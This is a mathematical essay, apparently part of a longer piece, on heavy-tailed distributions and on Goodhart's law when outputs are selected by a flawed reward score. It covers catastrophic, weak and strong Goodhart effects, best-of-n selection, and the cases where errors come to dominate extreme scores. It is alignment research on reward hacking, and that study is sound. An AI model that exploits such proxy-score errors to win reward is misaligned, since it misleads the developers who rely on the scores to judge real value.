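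The exceptions among light tails are less contrived. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) compares a density proportional to exp(−x − √x) with one proportional to exp(−x + √x). Both are light-tailed. When two draws from the first density add up to a very large total, one of them makes up nearly all of it. With the second density, the two draws are almost equal, even though its tail is heavier. For a total of 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 24 times as likely as 50 and 50 under the first density, but about 1/24 as likely under the second.

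The curvature of −log f explains the difference, as it did for the splits in the previous section, and the speed at which the tail falls has almost no effect. Adding √x to the exponent's linear term makes −log f concave, while subtracting it makes −log f convex. Gamma distributions, with densities proportional to x^(c−1)·e⁻ˣ, lie between the two patterns, because the fraction of the total that each term supplies has the same distribution whether the total is 10 or 10,000.

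For Lehtomaa's first density, neither principle holds. As the threshold t rises, the share of sums above t in which one term alone exceeds t tends to about 23%, whereas the catastrophe principle requires 100% and the conspiracy principle 0%. In the other cases, one term usually falls a little short of t and an ordinary second term makes up the difference. Nair and colleagues give an example that could easily arise in practice. The smaller of an exponential variable and a Pareto variable with α > 1 is light-tailed but violates the conspiracy principle. Its tail is a power law multiplied by an exponential, so it resembles a heavy tail that some limit eventually cuts off.

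### Slow convergence

Lognormal variables and Weibull variables with k just below 1 satisfy the catastrophe principle, but sometimes only at thresholds that no real sum would reach. A result in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) helps explain why. If a smooth distribution has hazard rate q, a high threshold t can be lowered by only a small fraction of 1/q(t) before the chance that a draw exceeds it changes noticeably. Since an ordinary second term effectively lowers the threshold for the first, the principle is accurate only when ordinary terms are small compared with 1/q(t).

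For a Pareto variable, 1/q(t) is t/α, so it soon becomes much larger than an ordinary term. For a Weibull variable, it grows only as t^(1−k), so when k = 0.9, a tenfold increase in t raises it by 26%. The table gives results for sums of two terms, with m = 0 for the lognormals and scale 1 for the Weibulls.

| Distribution | Threshold t | 1/q(t) | Sums above t in which one term exceeds t |
|---|---|---|---|
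| Pareto, tail x⁻² | 100 | 50 | 96% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 100 | 21 | 91% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 23% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 15 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 48% |

The principle works well for one lognormal and badly for the other, even though a single draw exceeds the threshold about twice in a million tries for both. The difference arises because an ordinary draw is about 1 in both cases, which is small compared with 21 but not with 1.0. For the Weibull, the principle is still wrong about half the time at a threshold of 1,000, which a single draw exceeds with probability e⁻⁵⁰¹. We can therefore infer little about the extreme sums in a sample of realistic size from knowing that a distribution is subexponential.

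### Terms that depend on each other

Every result so far assumes independent terms. Foss and Richards distinguish two ways dependence can break the pattern. The sum of two terms might often exceed x when neither term does, or both terms might often exceed x together. They use "the principle of the big jump" for cases where the first possibility is negligible, and "the principle of the *single* big jump" where both possibilities are.

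Their main theorem covers terms that depend on each other only through some common background, such as the weather behind a set of insurance claims. Once the background is known, the terms must be independent. Each term's overall tail must be roughly proportional to the same subexponential tail, and the background must not have too strong an influence. More exactly, any background state that makes a large term vastly more likely must itself be much rarer than a large term. Under these conditions,

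Pr(Y₁ + … + Yₙ > x) ~ Pr(Y₁ > x) + … + Pr(Yₙ > x),

just as for independent terms.

The principle fails when the background is too strong. In one of their examples, each term is the sum of a private part and a shock common to all the terms, and both parts have power-law tails. Suppose there are ten terms, the private parts have tail x⁻³, and the shock has the heavier tail x⁻². The shock counts ten times in the total, so the total exceeds t whenever the shock exceeds t/10, which has probability 100/t². The ten terms' individual probabilities of exceeding t add up to only about 10/t². When the total is extreme, all ten terms are usually large and nearly equal, as under the conspiracy principle, even though each term is heavy-tailed.

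If the tails are swapped, so that the private parts have tail x⁻² and the shock has tail x⁻³, the single-big-jump principle holds again. The shock alone pushes the total above t with probability 1,000/t³, which is small compared with the private parts' 10/t² once t is well above 100.

Errors in scoring could have a shared part of this kind. If several reward models learn from the same raters and a developer adds up their scores, a fault in the raters' choices may enter every score at once. (Dependence between an answer's error and its true value is a different matter.)

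The background can also affect the shape of the tail. Foss and Richards consider two terms that each exceed x with probability exp(−x^β), where both share a β drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If β is very close to 0, both tails are so heavy that each term exceeds even an enormous x more than a third of the time. For large x, the second term exceeds x in about 22% of the cases in which the first does. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make the probability greater than 1.) The principle of the big jump still holds, because the sum hardly ever exceeds x unless at least one term does. But the principle of the *single* big jump fails, because both terms exceed x in about one in eight of the cases where the sum does. Keeping β above some positive minimum makes the single big jump principle hold again.

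Terms can also be dependent because they follow one another in time. Matsui, Mikosch and Wintenberger (2023) study series whose extreme values come in clusters in *Self-normalized partial sums of heavy-tailed time series*. Suppose each value equals half the previous one plus a new independent draw with a power-law tail. One huge draw then raises the following values by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of its size, so the cluster adds up to twice the original draw. The large sum still comes from one draw, but the effect of that draw is spread over several terms. With α = 0.5, the average ratio of the sum to its largest term doubles from 2 to 4.

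Long spells in an unusual state can also produce a large sum without any extreme draw. In *The principle of a single big jump*, Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) study how likely a running total is ever to exceed a high level y if it falls by a per step on average. When it does, and the steps are independent, the total usually follows its average path until a single jump, at some step n, covers the whole distance y + na. They show that this still holds when a background process changes the distribution of the steps. But if some background states push the total upwards, long spells in those states must be rare enough compared with big jumps. Otherwise the total could climb to y through many ordinary steps.

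Physical limits can also make the terms dependent. In *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019) consider a particle that moves at a fixed speed v for a time T and changes direction at random. The lengths of its straight runs have a power-law tail with α > 1. A run of length R takes up R/v of the time, so a long run leaves less time for others. To account for this, the paper replaces the number of terms n with the average number of runs that would fit into the remaining time, T − R/v. This recovers the known probability of distances comparable to vT. One long run usually accounts for such a distance, and the particle cannot travel farther than vT.

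## Whether a very high score reflects value or error

When one term supplies nearly all of an extreme score, the tails of the true value V and the error X determine which of the two it is likely to be. We assume for now that V and X are independent, although in practice they often aren't.

### How a high score reweights the true value

A developer keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward U is at least t. An output with true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, which has probability F̄_X(t − v). Among the outputs that pass, the density of V is therefore proportional to

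f_V(v) · F̄_X(t − v).

Dividing by F̄_X(t), which doesn't depend on v, turns the second factor into a weight:

w(v) = F̄_X(t − v) / F̄_X(t).

An output with value 0 has weight 1, and an output with weight 3 is three times as likely to pass. The expected true value of the outputs that pass is the weighted average

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[V · w(V)] / E[w(V)].

If the error is subexponential, the weight approaches 1 at every fixed v as t grows. With the error tail x⁻³, an output of value 2 is almost twice as likely to pass as an output of value 0 when t = 10. At t = 100 it is only 6% more likely, and at t = 1,000 only 0.6%. Passing the filter then barely depends on the true value, so the outputs that pass are close to a random sample of V.

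If the error is exponential with rate k, the weight is e^(kv) for every v up to t. With k = 1, an output of value 2 is 7.4 times as likely to pass as an output of value 0 at any threshold of 2 or more. Raising the threshold further discards more outputs without increasing the advantage of good ones.

If the error has a lighter tail, the weight for any positive v grows without limit as t rises. With a standard normal error, an output of value 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as an output of value 0 at t = 10, and about 35 quadrillion times as likely at t = 20.

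For a true value that is standard normal, with mean 0, the three kinds of error give these expected values of V:

| Error | t = 10 | t = 20 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail x⁻³ | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

The gain in the middle row equals k times the variance of V. It is finite because V has a lighter tail than the error. If V were also exponential with mean 1, its expected value would grow like t/2.

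El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same three patterns. In two of their cases, the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. If the error is exponential with mean 0.1, about a tenth of candidates score above 1, and their true value averages 0.9. The true value of the best-scoring millionth also averages 0.9. If the error follows a power law, the average true value rises with the score and then falls back. The error in one of their plots has tail index 2.5 and is usually around 0.01. With that error, the average true value is 0.98 for scores above 1.01, 0.64 for scores above 2 and 0.52 for scores above 10. When value and error are both normal, the average true value keeps rising with the score.

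If value and error are independent, E[V | U ≥ t] is never below E[V], so selection does at least as well on average as choosing at random. For any fixed error x, an output passes only if V is at least t − x, and a minimum requirement on V can't lower its average.

### Errors that cancel the whole gain

Kwa and colleagues prove when the expected value falls all the way back to E[V]. Their Theorem 5 assumes that V and X are independent and that

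- V has a finite mean,
- X is subexponential, and
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that tᵖ · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy reward rises without limit, but the true value ends no higher than if the developer had not selected at all.

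The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. The boundaries depend on a function h(t) that grows without limit, but so slowly that raising or lowering the threshold t by h(t) hardly changes the probability that the error exceeds it. For a Pareto error, h(t) = √t grows slowly enough.

*Between −h and h*, the weight is close to 1 throughout, so V keeps its original shape. As h grows, this range covers almost all of V's distribution. The other three ranges could still change the average, so the proof has to show that each one's contribution goes to zero.

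Below −h, the weight is less than 1. Because V has a finite mean, values in this range contribute less and less to its average as h grows, even before the weighting.

When V is between h and t − h, the value and the error must both be fairly large for their sum to reach t. For a subexponential error, this combination is much rarer than a single huge error. Kwa and colleagues show that its probability is negligible compared with F̄_X(t)/t. Since V is less than t in this range, the range's contribution to the average of V vanishes.

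When the value is above t − h, it comes close to the threshold or exceeds it on its own. Such outputs are rare, but each one adds at least about t to the total, so their contribution to the average is roughly t · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t), which goes to zero by the third condition.

### Errors that leave the gain unlimited

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. Suppose that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and

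F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞, whatever the tail of V looks like. Normal errors satisfy the condition, but exponential errors don't, because their ratio stays at e⁻ᵏ. Neither theorem therefore covers the exponential case.

The proof picks any number c and compares outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. To pass the threshold, an output of the first kind needs an error above t − c, while t − c − 1 is always enough for the second kind. The odds in favour of the first kind are therefore at most

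[F̄_X(t − c) / F̄_X(t − c − 1)] · 1 / Pr(V > c + 1).

The second factor may be large, but it doesn't change with t, and the first factor goes to zero as t increases. For example, if value and error are both standard normal, only about 1 in 740 outputs has a value above 3. But with c = 2 and t = 20, values above 3 outnumber values below 2 by more than 50,000 to 1 among the outputs that pass. The same argument works for any c, so the expected value of the outputs that pass grows without bound as t increases.

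If V and X are both normal with mean 0, the exact answer is a straight line:

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the two standard deviations. When these are equal, half of any score is value on average. When the error's standard deviation is three times as large, only a tenth is. In both cases the next point of score still buys as much value as the last one did. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, describe how this calculation once persuaded Thomas that a flawed proxy was "inefficient, but it's not doomed". Their post argues that the normal distribution makes a misleading default, because its tails are much lighter than those of most things in the world.

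### When true value is heavy-tailed too

Value may be heavy-tailed too. If the value V and the error X are both subexponential, and V exceeds any high threshold t about c times as often as X does, then an extreme score comes from value with probability c/(1 + c).

A difference in scale can matter a lot or very little, depending on the tails. Suppose values are typically half the size of errors. If both are Pareto variables with α = 2, errors exceed every high threshold four times as often as values do, so value accounts for a fifth of extreme scores at any level. If the error tail is instead exp(−√x), the value tail is exp(−√(2x)), and errors exceed 100 about 63 times as often as values do and exceed 400 about 4,000 times as often.

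Even when almost every extreme score is an error, the expected value can still rise. The table keeps the error tail at x⁻² and varies the tail of V, where both variables have a minimum of 1:

| Tail of V | Ordinary mean of V | Chance that value supplied a score above 10,000 | Expected V given such a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v⁻² | 2.0 | 50% | About 10,000 |
| v⁻²·⁵ | 1.7 | 1% | 167 |
| v⁻³ | 1.5 | 0.01% | 3.0 |
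| v⁻⁴ | 1.3 | 0.000001% | 1.3 |

In the second row, 99 of every 100 such outputs are ordinary, but the other one has a value of about 17,000. As t rises, genuine successes become rarer, but their value grows fast enough that the average rises without limit. The third row is the borderline, where the average stays at twice its ordinary level. The conclusion of Theorem 5 holds only in the last row, which is why the theorem requires p to be greater than 1.

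If V has the heavier tail by the same margin, Theorem 5 applies with the two variables swapped. The expected error then returns to its ordinary mean, and almost all of an extreme score comes from value.

If the value is heavy-tailed, harder selection can also take longer to backfire when the errors have even heavier tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example with a tail index of 6 for the value and 2.5 for the error, in which harder selection begins to backfire only when it keeps about one candidate in four million.

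Thomas and Kwa were considering an AI system that writes many research proposals on AI safety, from which people keep the ones they rate highest. V is the real quality of a proposal and X is the raters' error. Nobody knows how heavy the tail of V is here, so they recommend making sure that the errors are light-tailed. They also list reasons to distrust the model. Training does more than filter outputs by score, and ambitious proposals probably vary more in quality and are harder to judge, which would make V and X dependent.

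### One large error in a thousand outputs

Limits as t → ∞ don't say how high a score has to be before error takes over. Consider a scorer that is almost always exactly right. The true value is standard normal. The error is zero for 999 outputs in 1,000, and for the remaining one it is a Pareto variable with minimum 1 and α = 3, so that

Pr(X > x) = x⁻³/1000 for x ≥ 1.

By ordinary standards this is an excellent scorer. The error's standard deviation is 0.055, and the correlation between score and true value is 0.9985.

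The simplest way to find the source of a high score is to compare how often each term exceeds t on its own. Value exceeds 2 about 180 times as often as the error does, and exceeds 4 twice as often. But the error exceeds 5 28 times as often as value does. The reversal is abrupt because value's normal tail shrinks by a factor of 110 between 4 and 5, while the error's tail only halves.

This comparison makes the scorer look slightly better than it is, because an output with a large error also has a true value, which may be positive. For example, an error of 3 and a value of 1.5 give a score of 4.5, although neither exceeds 4. The next table includes such combinations.

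| Threshold t | Pr(V > t) against Pr(X > t) | Outputs scoring above t that contain an error | Expected V of outputs scoring above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 to 1 for value | 1.3% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 36 to 1 for value | 7% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2 to 1 for value | 47% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 28 to 1 for error | 97% | 0.9 |
| 10 | Over 10¹⁷ to 1 for error | Almost 100% | 0.3 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 would improve the outputs as expected, but raising it from 4 to 5 would remove most of the gain, even though every score would go up.

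### Best-of-n

Developers rarely fix a threshold in advance. A common alternative is best-of-n, where they draw n outputs from the base policy (the model before any optimisation for reward), score them all and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger selection for proxy reward.

Best-of-n amounts to a threshold that the batch sets for itself. Suppose the second-highest score in the batch is s. All we then know about the winner is that it scored above s, so it is distributed like any output with U > s. As n grows, s rises, and the results for high thresholds carry over. (How much reward best-of-n can gain for a given n is a separate matter, which bears on its use as a safeguard.)

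The second and third columns below show the levels that one draw in n exceeds for the scorer that makes one large error in a thousand outputs.

| n | Typical largest true value | Typical largest error | Batches in which the winner contains an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 25,000 | 3.9 | 2.9 | About 50% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

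At n = 1,000, the top score usually reflects true value, because a batch contains one error on average and that error is seldom large enough to matter. At n = 100,000, the largest value and the largest error are nearly the same size, but an output with an error gets the top score more than four times in five, because its true value adds to its score. At n = 1,000,000, the top-scoring output almost always has an error of about 10 and an unremarkable true value. Increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 therefore lowers the average true value of the top-scoring output from about 3.1 to about 0.4.

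Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. They drew V from either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail of index 10. They scaled V to a standard deviation of 2 and most of the errors to a standard deviation of 1, so value accounted for four-fifths of the variance in the score.

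With normal errors, the winner's true value rose steadily with n. The heavy-tailed errors were lognormal or Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, and each was combined with both kinds of V, giving six cases. In five of them, the true value rose at first and began to decline at around n = 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, which combined the lighter-tailed t errors (5 degrees of freedom) with the heavy-tailed V, it peaked near the top of the range of n. With Lévy errors, whose tail index of ½ gives them an infinite mean, the winner's true value never rose noticeably above zero.

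These simulations use artificial errors, so they can't show which kind of error real reward models have. But they show that the decline predicted for t → ∞ can begin in batches of a few hundred, even when the score is mostly value.

### Results too good to believe

Statisticians reach the same conclusions with Bayes' rule. They treat the distribution of V as a prior belief about an output and update it on the exact score. This uses the same formula that describes how a fixed total is likely to divide.

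Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a programme that tests thousands of health interventions. The quality of the interventions is standard normal, and each trial measures it with normal noise. The best estimate of an intervention's quality is half its measured result if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth if the standard deviation is 3. If the programme ran a thousand trials of each kind, the ten best raw results would come almost entirely from the noisier trials, and those interventions would likely be much worse than their measured results.

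If a reader can't tell which trials were noisy, a high result is also evidence that its trial was noisy, so a higher result can mean lower expected quality. In Neyman's model, expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a result of 2.5, then falls to about 0.52 at 4.5. Above that it rises again, because even in the noisier trials, each extra point of result adds a tenth of a point to expected quality.

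In a more realistic version, each trial's noise level follows a lognormal distribution, so it has no upper limit. The noise in any one trial is still normal, but averaging over the unknown noise levels gives it a heavy tail. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and falls for higher results. No result is high enough to show that an intervention is probably in the top quarter.

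If V is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², the point where good news turns bad can be read off the distribution of scores. A result known as Tweedie's formula, which *Too Much Good News is Bad News* applies to this problem, gives

E[V | U = u] = −σ² · d/du log f_U(u),

where f_U is the density of the score. The expected value falls as the score rises wherever the graph of log f_U curves upwards. For the scorer with one large error in a thousand outputs, f_U looks normal at ordinary scores, and the formula gives an expected value close to u. Far out, f_U is proportional to u⁻⁴, and the formula gives 4/u. The most impressive score to see is about 3.9, for which the expected value is 3.5. A score of 10 implies a value of only about 0.4.

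Tom Cunningham's essay gives an example from online experiments, where a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. An improvement of 2%, with a margin of error of 1%, is persuasive. An improvement of 50% with the same margin suggests that somebody set up the experiment incorrectly. Cunningham's explanation is that mistakes in running experiments have a heavier tail than either the random variation between users, which is close to normal, or the effects of product changes, which are themselves thought to be heavy-tailed.

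An extreme result can also be more credible than a moderate one, if true effects have a heavier tail than errors. Cunningham compares two drugs. One is associated with 5% more birth defects, which probably reflects differences between the women who took it and those who didn't. The other is associated with 500% more, and is probably harmful. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made a similar point about chimney sweeps, whose death rate from scrotal cancer was some 200 times that of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils. Hidden differences between groups are common but seldom produce such a large ratio.

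In 1961, Bruno de Finetti gave an early Bayesian account of why to discount outliers. Later statisticians worked out general conditions, mostly for power-law tails. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) extends them to subexponential densities. If the error has such a density, and the prior density is negligible compared with it far from the centre, the observer's belief about V returns to the prior as the reading becomes more extreme.

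This condition is weaker than the one in Theorem 5 because it concerns the whole belief rather than its average. With the value tail v⁻²·⁵ and the error tail x⁻² from the earlier table, the belief returns to the prior, but the expected value still grows without limit.

Andrade and Omey also consider a prior whose tail density is c times that of the error. They describe this outcome too as rejection of the outlier, but their theorem implies only partial rejection. As the reading grows, its density approaches (c + 1) times that of the error, so only 1/(c + 1) of the posterior probability stays near the prior, and the rest moves out with the reading. This split matches the odds for two heavy tails.

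A second measurement can make it likely that an extreme reading reflects value. Suppose the density of V falls as v⁻⁶ and that of the error as x⁻⁴. A single reading of 100 is probably an error, since an error that large is around 10,000 times as likely as a value that large. If two readings with independent errors both come out near 100, either the value is huge or both errors are, and the joint density of two such errors falls as x⁻⁸. The odds are then around 10,000 to 1 in favour of value. If V is normal, however, its tail is so light that, for a high enough reading, any fixed number of coinciding errors is more likely than a value that large.

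Theorems of this kind cover simple models, often with a single unknown quantity. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the proofs "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use.

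## When chasing a flawed score is useless and when it is harmful

If value and error are independent, selecting outputs by proxy reward may not improve them, but it can't make them worse on average, because a better output needs less error to pass the threshold. So if selected outputs are worse on average than unselected ones, value and error must be dependent. Even with independence, harder selection can do worse than milder selection, as it did for the scorer that makes one large error in a thousand outputs.

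### The word "catastrophic"

Kwa and colleagues call optimisation "catastrophic" when it ends up no better than not optimising. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The commenter also feared that an AI company might read the theorem as proof that optimisation does no harm in the worst case.

A co-author of the post replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network learning a new skill completely loses an old one but doesn't become much worse than chance at it. The co-author also argued that the starting point may itself be bad. Developers train a language model on human feedback because the base policy isn't good enough, so a model that ends up no better is a failure.

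### An unbiased score that selects the worst outputs

Suppose the true value V is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The error is zero when V is +1, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when V is −1. Outputs of either kind receive their true value on average, so the score is unbiased. Its correlation with V is 0.82.

A good output always scores exactly 1. A threshold of exactly 1 works very well because all the good outputs pass, only 2.3% of the bad ones do, and V averages 0.96 among those that pass. With any higher threshold, only bad outputs can pass, so the average is −1.

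Best-of-n shows the same reversal:

| n | Chance that the winner is good | Expected V of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 30 | 71% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 32% | −0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | −1.00 |

With more than 60 outputs, picking one at random would be better. Heavy tails don't cause this, since the errors are normally distributed, and even bounded errors would have the same effect. If the error on a bad output were +3 or −3 with equal chance, bad outputs would score 2 or −4, and the top score would still usually go to a bad one.

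When the value V and the error X are dependent, the weight on an output of value v is proportional to Pr(X ≥ t − v | V = v). This probability can fall as v rises if worse outputs have larger errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selection makes V fall without limit. V is never positive, and −V is exponential with mean 1. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V. Only its tail changes, from a power law of index 4 at V = 0 towards one of index 3 as V becomes very negative. As the threshold t rises, errors with index 3 become more common relative to those with index 4, so selection increasingly favours outputs with very negative V. The average V falls very slowly, roughly as −√(ln t) for large t, so doubling the fall requires raising the threshold from t to t⁴.

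### A counterexample with the wrong limit

Kwa and colleagues looked for a weaker assumption that could replace independence. One candidate is that the score is unbiased and the error is light-tailed at every value of V. They give a counterexample in a footnote, in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to 0, the ordinary mean of V, as t grows.

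The limit is actually 1. For large t, an output with V = v in the noisy band passes with a probability roughly proportional to

exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) · exp(tv/4) · exp(−v²/8).

The first factor is the same for every output and the last barely varies within the band. The middle factor increases with v, and does so more steeply as t rises. At t = 20, it is 148 times as large for v = 1 as for v = 0. The outputs that pass therefore concentrate near the top edge of the band as t rises. Outputs can also pass without any error if V is at least t, but at t = 10 these are fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of those that pass. Numerical integration gives an average V among passing outputs of 0.57 at t = 10, 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

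So the example isn't catastrophic in the paper's sense, because selection still beats choosing at random. But it refutes the proposed assumption, because the average value stops growing. If the same normal error applied to every output independently of V, the average would rise as t/5 and reach 20 at t = 100. Removing the errors from the best outputs instead caps the gain at 1.

Chasing the score would be harmful if the errors instead affected only outputs with V between −3 and −2, because the same calculation would then give a limit of −2.

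One caveat in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is that very good research plans might be easier to evaluate, since a formal proof, for instance, can be checked efficiently. But if errors vanish for excellent plans and stay large for mediocre ones, the most extreme scores will go to mediocre plans.

### Weak, strong and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify outcomes by the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring outputs. Under their *weak* Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero and further optimisation is useless; under the *strong* law, it becomes negative and further optimisation is harmful. Most of their results assume independence, in which case the tail of the error determines which law applies. When V has an upper bound, the weak law holds for exponential errors and the strong law holds for power-law errors.

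A power-law error can produce a negative correlation because large errors tend to overshoot. Suppose the error has tail index α > 1. An output of value v needs an error of at least t − v to pass, and given that it passes, its expected score is

t + (t − v)/(α − 1).

With α = 2.5 and a threshold of t = 10, outputs of value 0 that pass score 16.7 on average, while those of value 1 score 16. The worse outputs need a larger error to pass, so they exceed the threshold by more on average. Among outputs that pass, a higher score therefore predicts a lower value. Raising the threshold lowers the average value of the outputs that pass, though never below the average for all outputs.

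El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this model to derive a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If the score's correlation with value is ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of the candidates may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about 14%, so keeping only the top 1% may be counterproductive.

The rule can be far too cautious when V has no upper bound. The scorer with one large error in a thousand has a correlation of 0.9985, so following the rule would mean keeping at least about 5% of outputs. But with normally distributed V, the outputs that scorer selected were still improving when only the top 0.15% remained.

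*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines the outcomes differently. It adds a *benign* case, in which the correlation between score and value vanishes among high scores but V still rises to its maximum. This happens, for example, when value and error are independent standard normal variables. Scores above 10 then exceed 10 by only about 0.2 on average, while the corresponding values have a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all of these values are high, but the differences in score are too small to predict much of the variation among them. Correlation among the highest scores is therefore a poor measure of whether optimisation is working.

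| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | V ends no higher than without optimisation |
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Score and value become uncorrelated among top scores |
| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Score and value become negatively correlated among top scores |
| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The correlation vanishes but V still rises to its maximum |
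| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The average of V stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | The average of V falls to its minimum |

By the 2025 definitions, the example with values of +1 and −1 is strong and the footnote's example is weak.

For value and error that are jointly normal with mean 0, Majka and El-Mhamdi find

E[V | U > t] ~ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

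where a is the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. They assume that a is greater than b, which makes the coefficient positive, and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. Without that assumption, it can. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the coefficient is −1/6, and V falls without limit.

But a + c is the covariance between score and value, so in the jointly normal case selection is harmful only if the score is negatively correlated with value from the start. A developer could detect that in ordinary outputs. The example with +1 and −1 is more worrying because its score looks good until the threshold passes 1.

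In their heavy-tailed example, the error depends strongly on the value. V is exponential with mean 1. For an output of value v, the error exceeds x with probability exp(−v(x^α − 1)) for x ≥ 1, so large errors occur mainly when v is close to zero. Over all outputs, the error has the Pareto tail x^(−α). As t grows, the average V of outputs scoring above t falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, roughly as t^(−α). It would return to 1 if value and error were independent. At t = 100, the average is about 0.0001 with α = 2 and 0.000001 with α = 3.

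In this example, the lighter tail does more damage, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The damage can depend more on which outputs have the large errors than on how heavy the tail is.

### Scores in unfamiliar situations

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy praised the 2023 post for using actual mathematics but found its independence assumption implausible. She argued that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different domains, and she didn't expect such failures to resemble independent random noise. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike replicas. Similarly, an expert can ordinarily judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

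The post's authors call independence a really strong assumption. They also acknowledge that the error X = U − V may be an unnatural quantity to single out, since what really exists may be pairs of scores and values. In reply to a critic, one of them defended independence as a toy model, arguing that some features of a plan raise its rating for good reasons, such as a solution to a real problem, while others raise it for bad ones, such as an optimistic tone, and that the two could be roughly unrelated. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues later examined appeared light-tailed, so they suggested that dependence explains why heavy optimisation lowered true value in earlier experiments.

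El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system in which the test used to choose an algorithm systematically underestimates how much a user's preference drifts towards content they have already seen. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the algorithm with the highest test score, 61,099, had a real satisfaction score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that satisfied the user most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

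Scarce resources can also make the error depend on value, even without randomness. Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true value is happiness x plus beauty y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Both are at least zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so true value is also about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. In the notation U = V + X, the error X is −y, so maximising the proxy increases the error by removing beauty, which is part of the true value.

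Neth builds on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which harm is guaranteed only when the neglected features can fall low enough. Neth's alternative condition is that at least one neglected feature matters so much that reducing it to its minimum would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it does worse than one following an uninformed policy. A less capable agent can still benefit from an imperfect proxy.

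### When value and error are both heavy-tailed

Majka and El-Mhamdi leave this case open when value and error are dependent. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 follow-up to the original post, drops the independence assumption. In the comments on it, a reader asked what the expected true value converges to. A co-author replied that it could be anything, unless one assumes a joint distribution for value and error and a particular selection method.

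The author nevertheless expected errors to have the heavier tail in practice, because measures so often stop tracking what people care about. The result then depends on how good the outputs with enormous errors are, and the author doubted that a random outcome overrated by ten trillion points would be good. The reader was more sceptical, arguing that if the theory allows any outcome, people can use it to justify any story about real proxies after the fact. The author acknowledged that errors might stay smaller than true value if the reward model is as capable as the model it scores and its developers keep updating it.

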